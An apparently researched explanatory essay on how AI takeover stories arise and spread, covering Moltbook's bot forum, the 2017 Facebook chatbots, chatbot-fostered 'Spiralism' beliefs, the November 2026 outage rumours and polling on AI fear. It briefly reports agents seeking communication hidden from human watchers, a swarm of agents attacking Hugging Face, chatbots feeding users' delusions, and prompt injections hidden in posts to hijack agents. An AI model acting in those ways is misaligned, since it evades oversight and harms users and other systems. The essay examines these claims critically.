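Harlan Stewart checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI* quotes his findings. Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI takeover, so he had no obvious motive to play the story down.

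Astral Codex Ten describes a similar case, in which a popular agent named Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, safe from "humans watching the feed". Its owner turned out to have created the messaging app it preferred. The agent was probably advertising for its owner, though readers thought it was acting for itself. The essay calls this a story of "excessive AI loyalty" rather than rebellion.

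Other people faked posts to make a point. According to the Daily Dot, one user published screenshots showing how they had told their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* mentions a Wired reporter who found it easy to pose as a bot with ChatGPT's help.

Some sceptics then overstated how much humans controlled the site's agents. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that called the site "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same article, Cobus Greyling, of the software firm Kore.ai, said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". But an owner who sets up an agent and leaves it running overnight has given it only very general direction. Stewart was more careful, telling Huamani that the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a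 topic that a human had chosen.

Researchers also disagreed about who was posting. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a study of how the agents influenced one another, accepted the site's account and stated that there were "no human users in the interaction loop".

### Measuring human and autonomous posting

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from autonomous activity by the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. An owner who steps in can make it post at any moment. Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

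CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification. Of these, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous, 54.8 percent counted as human-influenced and 29.9 percent fell in between. The 82 percent of agents with fewer than five posts could have been autonomous or human-influenced.

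Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six viral themes and compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of the site in early February.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post it | Fall in its share of posts after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
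| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only three began with an agent whose timing suggested human involvement. For the hostile posts, Li relied on their steep decline, reasoning that they disappeared because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But every theme became rarer, including the phrase "my human", which came from the site's own instructions to agents, so the novelty may have worn off. Hostile posts were also rare before the shutdown, at 0.43 percent of the total, or about one in 230, which people who knew Moltbook only from screenshots would not have known.

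The shutdown could also distort the timing measure. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with a 48-hour gap between. Its average gap is about 6.3 hours and the standard deviation is about 10, so its CoV is about 1.6. Under Li's rule, this agent would be labeled human-influenced even though it posted at perfectly regular intervals apart from the shutdown. The first version of Li's paper describes calculating the gaps from all of an author's posts and mentions no correction for the shutdown. Without one, the figure of 54.8 percent is too high, but it is hard to say by how much.

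The shutdown is also Li's main evidence that the method works. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-run agents came back first. But the gap alone would make agents that had also posted before the shutdown look irregular. Elsewhere in the paper, Li gives the opposite account, that scheduled agents resumed before their human operators did. In the first version, Li also reported that post content and owner profiles agreed with the timing, but in the larger dataset neither was clearly associated with it.

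Li acknowledges having no posts of known authorship to test the method on. Even a perfect measure of timing would show only when an owner stepped in, so an agent whose owner had told it to preach revolution every four hours would count as autonomous. The study gives good reason to doubt that the agents came up with the viral themes unprompted, but it doesn't establish that humans wrote them. The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it happened "while I slept".

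### What was still true after the checks

*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that its researchers found a key in Moltbook's public code that opened the site's entire database. The database held 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations between agents, some of which contained credentials for other services. Anyone with a token could post as that agent, and the researchers could also edit existing posts. Nobody can therefore be sure who wrote any post from before Moltbook fixed the last of these holes on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first made contact.

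The database listed only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents. Even the number of agents is unreliable, because Gal Nagli, a security researcher at Wiz, told Huamani that he had used his own agent to register a million accounts. If the site's total included those accounts, he was responsible for about two thirds of the agents that people feared.

The agents were also open to attack. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that criminals had uploaded 14 fake add-ons for OpenClaw, which posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected their users' computers. An analysis of Moltbook found that 2.6 percent of posts contained prompt injections, hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that reads them. The software developer Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" in agents that have access to private data, read text from strangers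 and can send messages out. Such an agent could leak its owner's email by following instructions in a post, even if it had no ambitions of its own.

Despite his findings, Stewart said that AI scheming "is a real thing that we should care about", according to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack easily passes Astral Codex Ten's test because it affected another company's systems, so people could tell that something had happened without a screenshot of agents discussing it.

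### The Facebook chatbots of 2017

The fear that machines were inventing a secret language had already made headlines in 2017. Kahn (2026) recounts the episode in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, drawing on Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers involved. A team from Facebook and Georgia Tech had trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The training gave the bots no incentive to stick to English, and they drifted into a shorthand in which "I i can i i i everything else" meant roughly that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest.

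Facebook's researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people. The bots had developed a shorthand that was useless for this, so the researchers changed the settings and continued the research. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and many reports suggested that the company had acted out of fear.

The bots really had produced the strange language in 2017, but the reason reported for stopping it was false. On Moltbook, it was doubtful whether machines had produced the alarming posts at all. Checking whether an output is authentic isn't enough, because a genuine transcript can still support a false story if the reader doesn't know what the system was trained to do or why somebody changed it.

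The two cases also have different technical explanations. Facebook's bots learned by trial and error, and they developed a shorthand because it helped them bargain. According to Kahn, the models on Moltbook were no longer learning and had mostly been trained to imitate human writing. A request for a private channel is a likely thing for such a model to write on a forum for bots, whether or not the channel would be useful to it. Kahn adds that future agents trained mainly by trial and error to cooperate might well develop codes that people struggle to read. Other researchers have observed such codes in experiments, so a report of one would not be absurd.

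### What fiction contributes

Science fiction can shape a takeover story by influencing both what AI models write and how people read it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, told Huamani that models learn from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI. An agent told to post on Moltbook will therefore produce something like a Reddit comment full of familiar ideas about AI. A New York Times passage on Simon Willison's Weblog describes the bots coaxing one another into talking like machines in a classic science fiction novel, and some observers taking the chatter at face value.

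The reader then recognises the plot. When a bot asks for a private channel, people who have seen *The Terminator* can fill in the rest of the story without further evidence, even though the bot hasn't threatened anyone. Someone who compares the bot to Skynet doesn't have to explain how a forum post would lead to an uprising.

News coverage may have the same influence as fiction. Batra believes the models' training data also included the reports about his 2017 experiment. If so, later bots imitated journalists' misleading story about bots with a secret language, and journalists reported the imitation as news.

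This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly expert opinion. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a paper on a dataset of the site's posts, cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the general behaviour of their training data, and wrote more of whatever attracted upvotes. These findings fit Mollick's explanation, but they aren't specific to science fiction. Researchers could test the explanation directly by comparing models trained with and without stories about rebellious machines. They could also show the same post to people who know such stories well and to people who don't.

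### Mapping a story as a network

People on forums usually tell a conspiracy theory in fragments, so its overall structure is hard to see. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) presents software that assembles the fragments into a network of actors and relationships, and uses it to compare an invented conspiracy with a real one.

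The invented conspiracy was Pizzagate, the claim that Hillary Clinton was involved in a child-trafficking ring based in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. It grew out of imaginative readings of hacked emails that WikiLeaks published in 2016, and a believer later fired a rifle in the restaurant. The real one was Bridgegate. In 2013, aides to New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, and their allies at the Port Authority closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor who had refused to endorse him. The researchers analysed 17,498 forum posts about Pizzagate and 385 news reports about Bridgegate.

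The software breaks each sentence into pairs of actors, which can be people, places or things, joined by a relationship. A sentence about emails stolen from John Podesta, the chair of Clinton's campaign, becomes "emails, stolen from, Podesta" and "Podesta, is, chair of Clinton campaign". The software replaces pronouns with names where it can, and groups phrases such as "Hillary" and "Clinton" under one actor. It then divides each group by meaning, so that the Clinton Foundation gets its own point in the network.

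To label the link between two actors, the software looks for verbs that are unusually common in sentences mentioning both:

score = ln(verb's share in sentences with both actors / verb's share in all sentences)

Here a verb's share is its proportion of all the verbs used. A verb like "is" appears everywhere, so its score is close to zero. If "threaten" made up 2 percent of the verbs in sentences about two actors but only 0.1 percent overall, it would score ln(20), or about 3.0.

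A clustering program then finds groups of actors with many links among themselves. Its results vary, so the researchers ran it repeatedly. For Pizzagate, they built the core of each group from actors that were grouped together in at least 70 percent of the runs. To check the networks, they compared them with New York Times diagrams of both affairs. The software found every actor in the diagrams and about 83 percent of the relationships.

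The four main parts of the Pizzagate network were Democratic politics, the Podesta brothers, casual dining, and child trafficking and Satanism. When the researchers removed the links that came from WikiLeaks, the parts separated completely. Only the theorists' interpretation of the emails had connected a presidential candidate to a pizzeria and a trafficking ring. The Bridgegate network, by contrast, stayed connected even without Bridget Kelly, one of the main conspirators, because New Jersey's politicians and officials had many other dealings with each other.

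The two stories also grew at different speeds. Pizzagate's full cast appeared within about a month, while Bridgegate's took nearly six years to emerge as investigations and trials turned up new people. Tangherlini and colleagues suggest that analysts could use such differences to help tell conspiracy theories from conspiracies.

They also warn that two cases are too few to generalise from. The Pizzagate material came from forum users and the Bridgegate material from journalists, so some of the differences may be between two kinds of writing. The test mainly detects whether the actors had other connections, so a false accusation against close colleagues would hold together, while a real plot between strangers, known only from one leaked document, would fall apart.

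That limits its use for stories about AI. The claim that an AI attack caused the outages of November 2026 looks somewhat like Pizzagate, since it joins a bank, an aviation regulator and an intelligence agency that otherwise have little connection. But a story about agents plotting on Moltbook would hold together if almost any element were removed, because the agents really were on the same site and replied to one another. The same is true of a story about an AI company and a government that have contracts with each other. The software also can't follow a story in real time and ignores the order of events, so it is better suited to studying a story afterwards than to stopping one.

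Mapping the evidence behind AI stories would be more useful than mapping their characters. Stewart did this on a small scale when he traced the sources of three screenshots that people relied on heavily to claim that agents were seeking secrecy. He found that two were linked to app marketing and the third to nothing, so the claim lost most of its support.

### When the chatbot tells the story

Chatbots also tell users about awakened machines. Astral Codex Ten describes a family of quasi-religious beliefs, sometimes called "Spiralism", that AI models produce in long conversations. It credits Adele Lopez with the standard account. The chatbot writes in flowery language about the light of consciousness emerging from the void to awaken it. It may adopt a new name, often "Nova", and a spiral as its symbol.

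In some cases the user comes to share the belief, which the essay counts as "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop in conversation with a chatbot. The user then becomes the "Flamebearer" in the story, the AI's human partner. The two must complete an initiation together and will then awaken other AIs and people. The initiation never ends, and the user always seems to be on the verge of a revelation. The essay notes that its summary makes the beliefs sound more orderly than they are, since most of the text is vague poetry about flames and awakening.

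These stories of awakening could make a takeover story easier to believe, though most of what the essay describes involves no hidden plot or seizure of power. They are also harder to check than Moltbook's screenshots. An outsider like Stewart can trace a public post, but a private conversation may have only one human reader, who may ask the same chatbot whether the awakening is real.

Astral Codex Ten doesn't estimate how many users this has happened to. Posts on Moltbook give a rough idea of how readily models take up the subject. By Li's count, 10.2 percent of posts were about consciousness before the shutdown and 4.0 percent after it. But Li searched for words as broad as "awareness" and "existence", and the site's instructions invited agents to start discussions about "AI/agent life". These figures therefore don't measure how often a chatbot tells a person in private that it has woken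 up.

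## How the stories spread and fade

In November 2026, a week of computer failures in the United States set off rumours of a coordinated cyberattack, a 90-day blackout and an AI takeover. These rumours are easier to trace than most because the failures were public and the best-known prediction was for a specific date, 17 November.

### A week of failures

Microsoft 365, the email and office software used by businesses around the world, failed first. Grantham-Philips and colleagues date the outage to 11 November, and Watford dates it to 12–14 November. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. More failures followed on 16 and 17 November. The explanations below come from those two reports, ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and Walker's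 *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026).

| Date | What failed | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A hidden defect in a network fix from the summer, plus heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | All US flights | Cable work in Arkansas that flooded an older FAA system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
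| 16 November | United Airlines departures | A "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins on Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | An NSA network for classified messages | Routine maintenance, in which patched systems did not restart |

The failures came close together, but that alone is weak evidence of a common cause. According to Walker, Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. Yet the previous 30 days had seen only three major outages, compared with a typical five. If three outages fall at random within 30 days, the chance that all three land within seven days of each other is:

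3(7/30)² − 2(7/30)³ ≈ 0.14

A cluster like that would turn up by luck in about one such month in seven.

People also notice more failures once they start looking for them. Only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems on 17 November, and in a quieter week the problems might not have made national news. "No one notices when things go right," Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker.

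### The part that was true

No evidence emerged that the failures were linked or that anyone had attacked the systems. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the rush to patch the PHP flaws that AI had helped to find had caused some of the disruption, including the NSA's. Patching changes working software, which sometimes fails to restart afterwards.

It is unclear how many of the other failures had the same cause. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quotes a Washington Sun report that experts attribute most of them to attempts to fix flaws found by AI. Of the explanations in the table, only the NSA's mentions such a patch. The FAA was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable, and Microsoft did not say what its summer fix was for. Fong-Jones saw a familiar kind of cascading failure, in which one fault pushes extra traffic onto the remaining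 machines until they fail too.

The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages. Walker considers this possible, since engineers now produce code faster than reviewers can comfortably check it, but names no outage that anyone has traced to this cause. Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its outage.

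People can easily confuse three very different claims: "AI attacked the banks", "AI wrote bad code" and "people hurried to fix flaws that AI had found". Futurism, a technology news site, ran the headline "It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages", which someone who already feared an AI takeover could read as confirmation.

The partial truth also made the rumours harder to deny. An official who said that AI had nothing to do with the outages would have been wrong about the NSA. Officials had good grounds for saying that no cyberattack had caused the outages, but suspicious people could then point to the news on 24 November that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system.

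### How the blackout story grew

The date came from a routine test of the Emergency Alert System, which lets the government interrupt radio and television with warnings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) announced the 17 November test on 17 September, according to Newsroom America's *PolitiFact debunks Nov. 17 blackout claims* (2026). The announcement came nearly two months before the first outage. Federal law requires such a test at least once every three years, and this one would not reach mobile phones.

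Wilkins cites fact-checkers at the broadcaster France 24, who traced the blackout story to the test. After the test, an anonymous X account called Whale News Daily warned that the world's internet and banks would shut down that day and that people would wake to find their accounts empty. It advised them to keep cryptocurrency on an offline device. Short videos in French and Russian repeated the warning and cited the Microsoft outage as a sign that it was coming true.

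On 14 November a TikTok account posted a doctored video in which President Trump appears to say that "a 90-day blackout is going to happen before the end of the year". *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17* (Briceño, 2026) traced the footage to a press conference on 9 November, at which Trump announced no blackout. The account used the clip to promote buying cryptocurrency. It stood to gain from the alarm, as did the people marketing messaging apps who were linked to viral Moltbook screenshots.

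Other posts drew on real events. In September the Defense Department had announced a programme to help military bases run for at least 90 days without the civilian power grid. Watford reports that people cited this as a clue, and it may be the source of the 90-day figure. On 16 November CNN reported US intelligence that Iran was planning a possible "dirty bomb" attack in Washington. One Spanish-language TikTok post claimed that the blackout had already begun with the Microsoft outage and the ground stop.

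AI was only one of several interchangeable threats. The Facebook video that mentioned an "AI takeover" also suggested an electromagnetic pulse or a shutdown of the power grid. A story this loose can fit almost any bad news, but it is little evidence of how many people feared AI in particular.

Politicians added to the uncertainty. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, said it was unclear whether there was "some malignant activity" and asked for briefings. FEMA responded to the rumours on Facebook, saying "there is no secret emergency happening here".

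### Stockpiling and the day itself

CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* (2026) describes a surge in sales of generators and canned goods at Costco and Walmart. *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that generators were selling out on Costco's website. David Bellinger, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, partly blamed "apocalyptic concerns flaring up across social media".

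Shoppers had reason to stock up even if they believed no rumour, because they had just seen flights, email and bank payments fail within a few days. Britain, France and Germany had been urging their residents to prepare for emergencies, and the British government suggested a three-day supply. Vice President JD Vance told Americans they didn't need to rush out for food and water, but added that "you have to be prepared for everything".

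On 17 November the test interrupted television and radio as planned. Apple, Marriott and the NSA had problems the same day, but the 90-day blackout did not begin. Interest in emergency supplies continued after the deadline. Three days later, Diaz (2026) reported in *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* that many people were turning to "preppers", who prepare for disaster as a hobby, to learn self-reliance.

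No blackout started on 17 November, but the fake Trump had promised one by the end of the year, so that prediction could still come true. The claim that somebody had caused the outages had no deadline, so a believer could keep suspecting this even after giving up on the predicted blackout.

### Bots and the missing baseline

PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, analysed posts about six of the outages. It estimated which accounts were bots (accounts run by software) and which posts promoted conspiracy theories. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that suspected bots wrote about 30 percent of the conspiracy posts. Workday, in the table below, makes payroll and personnel software.

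| Outage | Bots' share of conspiracy posts | Bots' share of other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 26% | Not given |
| Workday | 34% | 27% |
| Bank of America | 31% | Not given |
| Chase (posts linking it to other outages) | 28% | Not given |

The 30 percent is less alarming when compared with the share of other posts that bots wrote. Workday is the only outage with both figures. Accounts that PeakMetrics suspected of being bots wrote 34 percent of the conspiracy posts about that outage and 27 percent of the other posts about it. People, or at least accounts that PeakMetrics didn't suspect, wrote the other 66 percent of the conspiracy posts. If the suspected bots' share of the conspiracy posts had also been 27 percent, there would have been about 10 percent fewer of those posts.

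For Microsoft, the bots' share of conspiracy posts was slightly below the ordinary Workday level. But the two outages may have attracted different accounts, so without a baseline for Microsoft, we can't tell whether bots favoured conspiracy theories about it.

Some bots clearly spread false stories. During the Microsoft outage, suspected bots published identical posts linking it to Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia and to bank failures in Japan and Paraguay. A fabricated statement attributed to Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, fed speculation that North Korean and Russian hackers were behind the banking trouble, though Sabin doesn't say who made it. PeakMetrics saw a small number of accounts aligned with foreign states, but a spokesperson said most of the bot activity was an attempt to game the platforms' algorithms. A bot that copies whatever is popular will also copy popular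 conspiracy theories, so some of the bots may have been repeating what the public was already saying.

Speculative posts about Microsoft's outage nearly tripled on its second day, after it had lasted more than 12 hours. Almost one in five posts that day offered an alternative explanation. Sabin concludes that the longer an outage continued without a clear explanation, the more room there was for conspiracy theories. This is plausible, but by Watford's dates the ground stop also happened on the second day, so people had two events to connect. The total number of posts may also have risen, and Sabin doesn't give the first day's share for comparison.

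More than half of the posts about Chase's outage linked it to other recent disruptions. PeakMetrics treats the idea that all the incidents were connected as the most popular theory, but someone who writes "first my email, now my bank" has linked two outages without alleging a plot. The figures depend on how well PeakMetrics separated such complaints from accusations.

### What posts reveal about belief

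The number of posts, like the number of likes on the Facebook video, doesn't show how many people believed the stories. One person can write fifty posts, and thousands of people can believe a story without posting anything. People also share rumours to mock them or to ask whether they are true. PeakMetrics counted posts rather than readers, so a post from a bot with no followers counted as much as a post from a celebrity.

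Polls come closer to measuring belief. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* asked 1,050 likely voters about the outages on 18, 19 and 22 November. Forty-six percent thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28 percent thought they were a coincidence, and 26 percent were unsure. The margin of error was 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap between the first two answers.

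So a large minority of voters suspected an attack after the supposed day of the blackout had passed. But the published answers don't include hurried patching, so respondents who thought it had caused several of the outages had no good option. Suspecting foreign hackers is also very different from believing in an AI takeover, or even in a US government cover-up. Without an earlier poll on the same question, it is impossible to tell whether suspicion was rising or already fading.

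A few days later, about two thirds of Americans said major outages had been happening more often than usual, according to YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026). Downdetector's figures show that outages were more frequent than usual that week, but not over the month as a whole. Sixty-five percent of respondents were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks, including 27 percent who were very worried. People can have this worry without believing a conspiracy theory, since hackers do attack American computer systems.

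### Why most stories stay small

Joseph Uscinski told Watford that a major event sparks conspiracy theories, which attract attention and then fade until the next event. A simple branching model, like those used for epidemics, shows how a story can spread for a while and still die out.

Suppose that each post of a story leads on average to R further posts. R is the story's reproduction number. One original post leads to R posts in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the original, is:

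1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R = 0.9, the total is 1/0.1, or 10 posts. With R = 0.98, it is 1/0.02, or 50. A 9 percent increase in R therefore makes the story five times as large, and it also makes the story last longer. The number of posts per round halves after about 7 rounds at R = 0.9, and after about 34 at R = 0.98. If each round takes three hours, halving takes about 20 hours in the first case and just over four days in the second. When R is above 1, the rounds grow on average until the story begins to run out of new people to reach.

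Luck makes the size of individual stories vary widely around these averages. If the number of further posts from each post follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, more than half of all stories end after one or two posts at both values of R. A small number of very large stories bring the averages up to 10 and 50, which is one reason why it is hard to forecast the next big one.

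In the model, a story can also grow in two ways: more accounts start it, or people who see it pass it on more often. If 1,000 accounts each start it independently, the average total is 1,000/(1 − R), so doubling the number of bots that start it doubles the total. A new outage can increase the total by more than that, because it gives everyone who sees the story a fresh reason to pass it on, which raises R. Raising R from 0.9 to about 0.967 would triple the eventual number of posts, as would tripling the number of accounts that start the story. The near-tripling during Microsoft's outage could have come from either.

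The model assumes that each post is independent and R is fixed, but real stories don't meet these assumptions. People are more likely to accept and share a claim they have seen several times. Kansas Press Association's *Why conspiracy theories thrive during uncertainty* (2026), an opinion article by an information scientist at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, argues that stories travel further when the people spreading them seem credible and belong to tightly linked communities. Recommendation algorithms can add to the spread by showing more videos about a suspicious outage to someone who has watched one.

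Other forces lower R. Most of the interested people eventually see the story, a good explanation may appear, and reporters turn to other subjects. People also no longer have a reason to share a warning about a particular date once that date has passed.

A few theories survive all this. The same article cites QAnon, a theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers, and the claim that aircraft trails contain secretly sprayed chemicals. Both have their own symbols and communities, and followers use them to interpret whatever happens next. The 17 November story had a date and some videos but little else to hold a community together. Believers in a larger theory could still adopt parts of it and cite the outages as further evidence.

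### Whether conspiracy belief has risen

The best long-run evidence does not show that belief in conspiracy theories is growing. In *Have Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Increased Over Time?* (2022), Uscinski, Enders and colleagues compared US polls on 46 conspiracy theories, some taken half a century apart, and polls on six theories in six European countries. They also tracked which groups Americans suspected of conspiring against them, and measured general conspiracy thinking from 2012 to 2021. They found no systematic increase on any of these measures.

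Uscinski had reached a similar conclusion with older material. For *American Conspiracy Theories* (2014), he and Joseph Parent examined more than 100,000 letters to American newspapers from 1890 to 2010. Talk of conspiracies peaked in the 1890s and again around 1950 but did not rise over the whole period. Editors chose which letters to print, so the letters are a less direct measure than polls.

Later evidence is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Williams and other researchers followed people in Australia and New Zealand month by month during the pandemic, and the title of their 2024 paper summarises the result: *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories—but not often*. Gallup's polls on the assassination of President Kennedy go back much further. The share of Americans who thought that more than one person was involved fell from 81 percent in 2001 to 65 percent in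 2023. That is a large decline, but most Americans still accepted the theory sixty years after the assassination.

Particular conspiracy theories can spread suddenly even when the average level of belief in such theories is stable. If roughly the same share of people are inclined to suspect plots from one decade to the next, some people will be ready to believe a new theory after each shock, and it can replace an older one without raising the overall level of belief. Social media may also have made conspiracy theories more visible without making more people believe them.

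The long-run studies are less informative about AI. The main measurements by Uscinski and colleagues end in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and pollsters tend to ask about theories that are already famous. Belief in AI takeover plots could be rising without showing up in any of these series. Detecting a rise would require asking the same question in the same words for years, as Gallup has done for the Kennedy assassination.

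## How public fear responds to what AI is seen to do

Pollsters have asked Americans about fear of AI more regularly than about conspiracy theories involving AI, so researchers can check whether particular events changed that fear. But most surveys measure opinion at a single moment, and comparable long-run data is rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*

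### Three accounts of how events cause fear

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Their ratings varied mainly along two dimensions. The first is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe and poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts' risk ratings mostly followed expected annual deaths.

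Slovic used these dimensions to explain why public alarm over an accident can be out of proportion to the number of victims. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public alarm because people think they understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar and dreaded system can cause far more because people take it as a sign of worse to come. If Slovic is right, even minor AI accidents should cause alarm, because AI is new, its workings are hard to see, and some experts think it could kill everyone.

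In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, described how media, groups and institutions enlarge or shrink public concern about a hazard. The process starts with an event or a report of one. Journalists, campaigners, officials and friends then choose which details to pass on and add their own interpretations. Concern tends to grow if coverage is heavy, experts dispute the facts, or the story is dramatic. People respond by avoiding a product, protesting, suing or demanding new rules. These responses have further consequences, which can spread from the victims to the company, then to its industry and even to other technologies.

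The theory of amplification can fit almost any outcome, because the same people who enlarge a concern can also shrink it. To test it fairly, researchers have to examine each stage separately. If amplification occurs, coverage and official reactions should come before public opinion changes, and strong amplification should affect more than the company responsible.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls. At first, experts know about the problem but the public ignores it. Then some event alarms the public, and people are optimistic that society can solve the problem. They gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. The problem then gets only occasional attention, though usually more than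 before the alarm, and the agencies and programmes created in response often survive. People can stay worried about something they seldom think about, so polls about worry test Downs's theory of attention only indirectly.

### ChatGPT and the months after it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. From 12 to 18 December, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series of results. The question had a longer introduction in 2021, but its wording has been the same since.

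| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

ChatGPT's release had no visible effect on public concern about AI in its first two weeks. Concern rose 14 points over the following seven months, while the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell by most of that amount.

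The delay fits social amplification. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the heads of leading laboratories signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But many people also tried ChatGPT during those months, so Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of using the product.

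Concern then stayed between 50 and 52 percent for three years. If worry followed Downs's cycle, it should have fallen by now. It should also have fallen if unfamiliarity were a large part of the fear, because many more people now use AI.

Evidence on whether using AI makes people less afraid of it is mixed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, education and other differences. Once they accounted for use, how much people had heard about AI made no difference. But people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it, so using it may not be what makes heavy users less pessimistic. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial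 Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 percent of daily users are worried about AI, almost the same as the share of all Americans (half). Alberto (2026), in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, cites a Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29 in which excitement about AI fell by 18 points in a year even among daily users.

Pew's flat line also misses some changes in how strongly people feel, because someone who goes from slightly more concerned than excited to terrified gives the same answer both times. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 55 percent said more harm in March 2026, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Part of that rise may be due to people making up their minds. On a similar question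 about education, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a 10-point rise in "more harm", while the share with no opinion fell from 15 to 9 percent.

Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI in its repeated survey with Bentley University improved for two years before cooling in 2026. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, according to Semafor. No single accident explains this increase, which developed over many months.

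### One injured pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull the taxi over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

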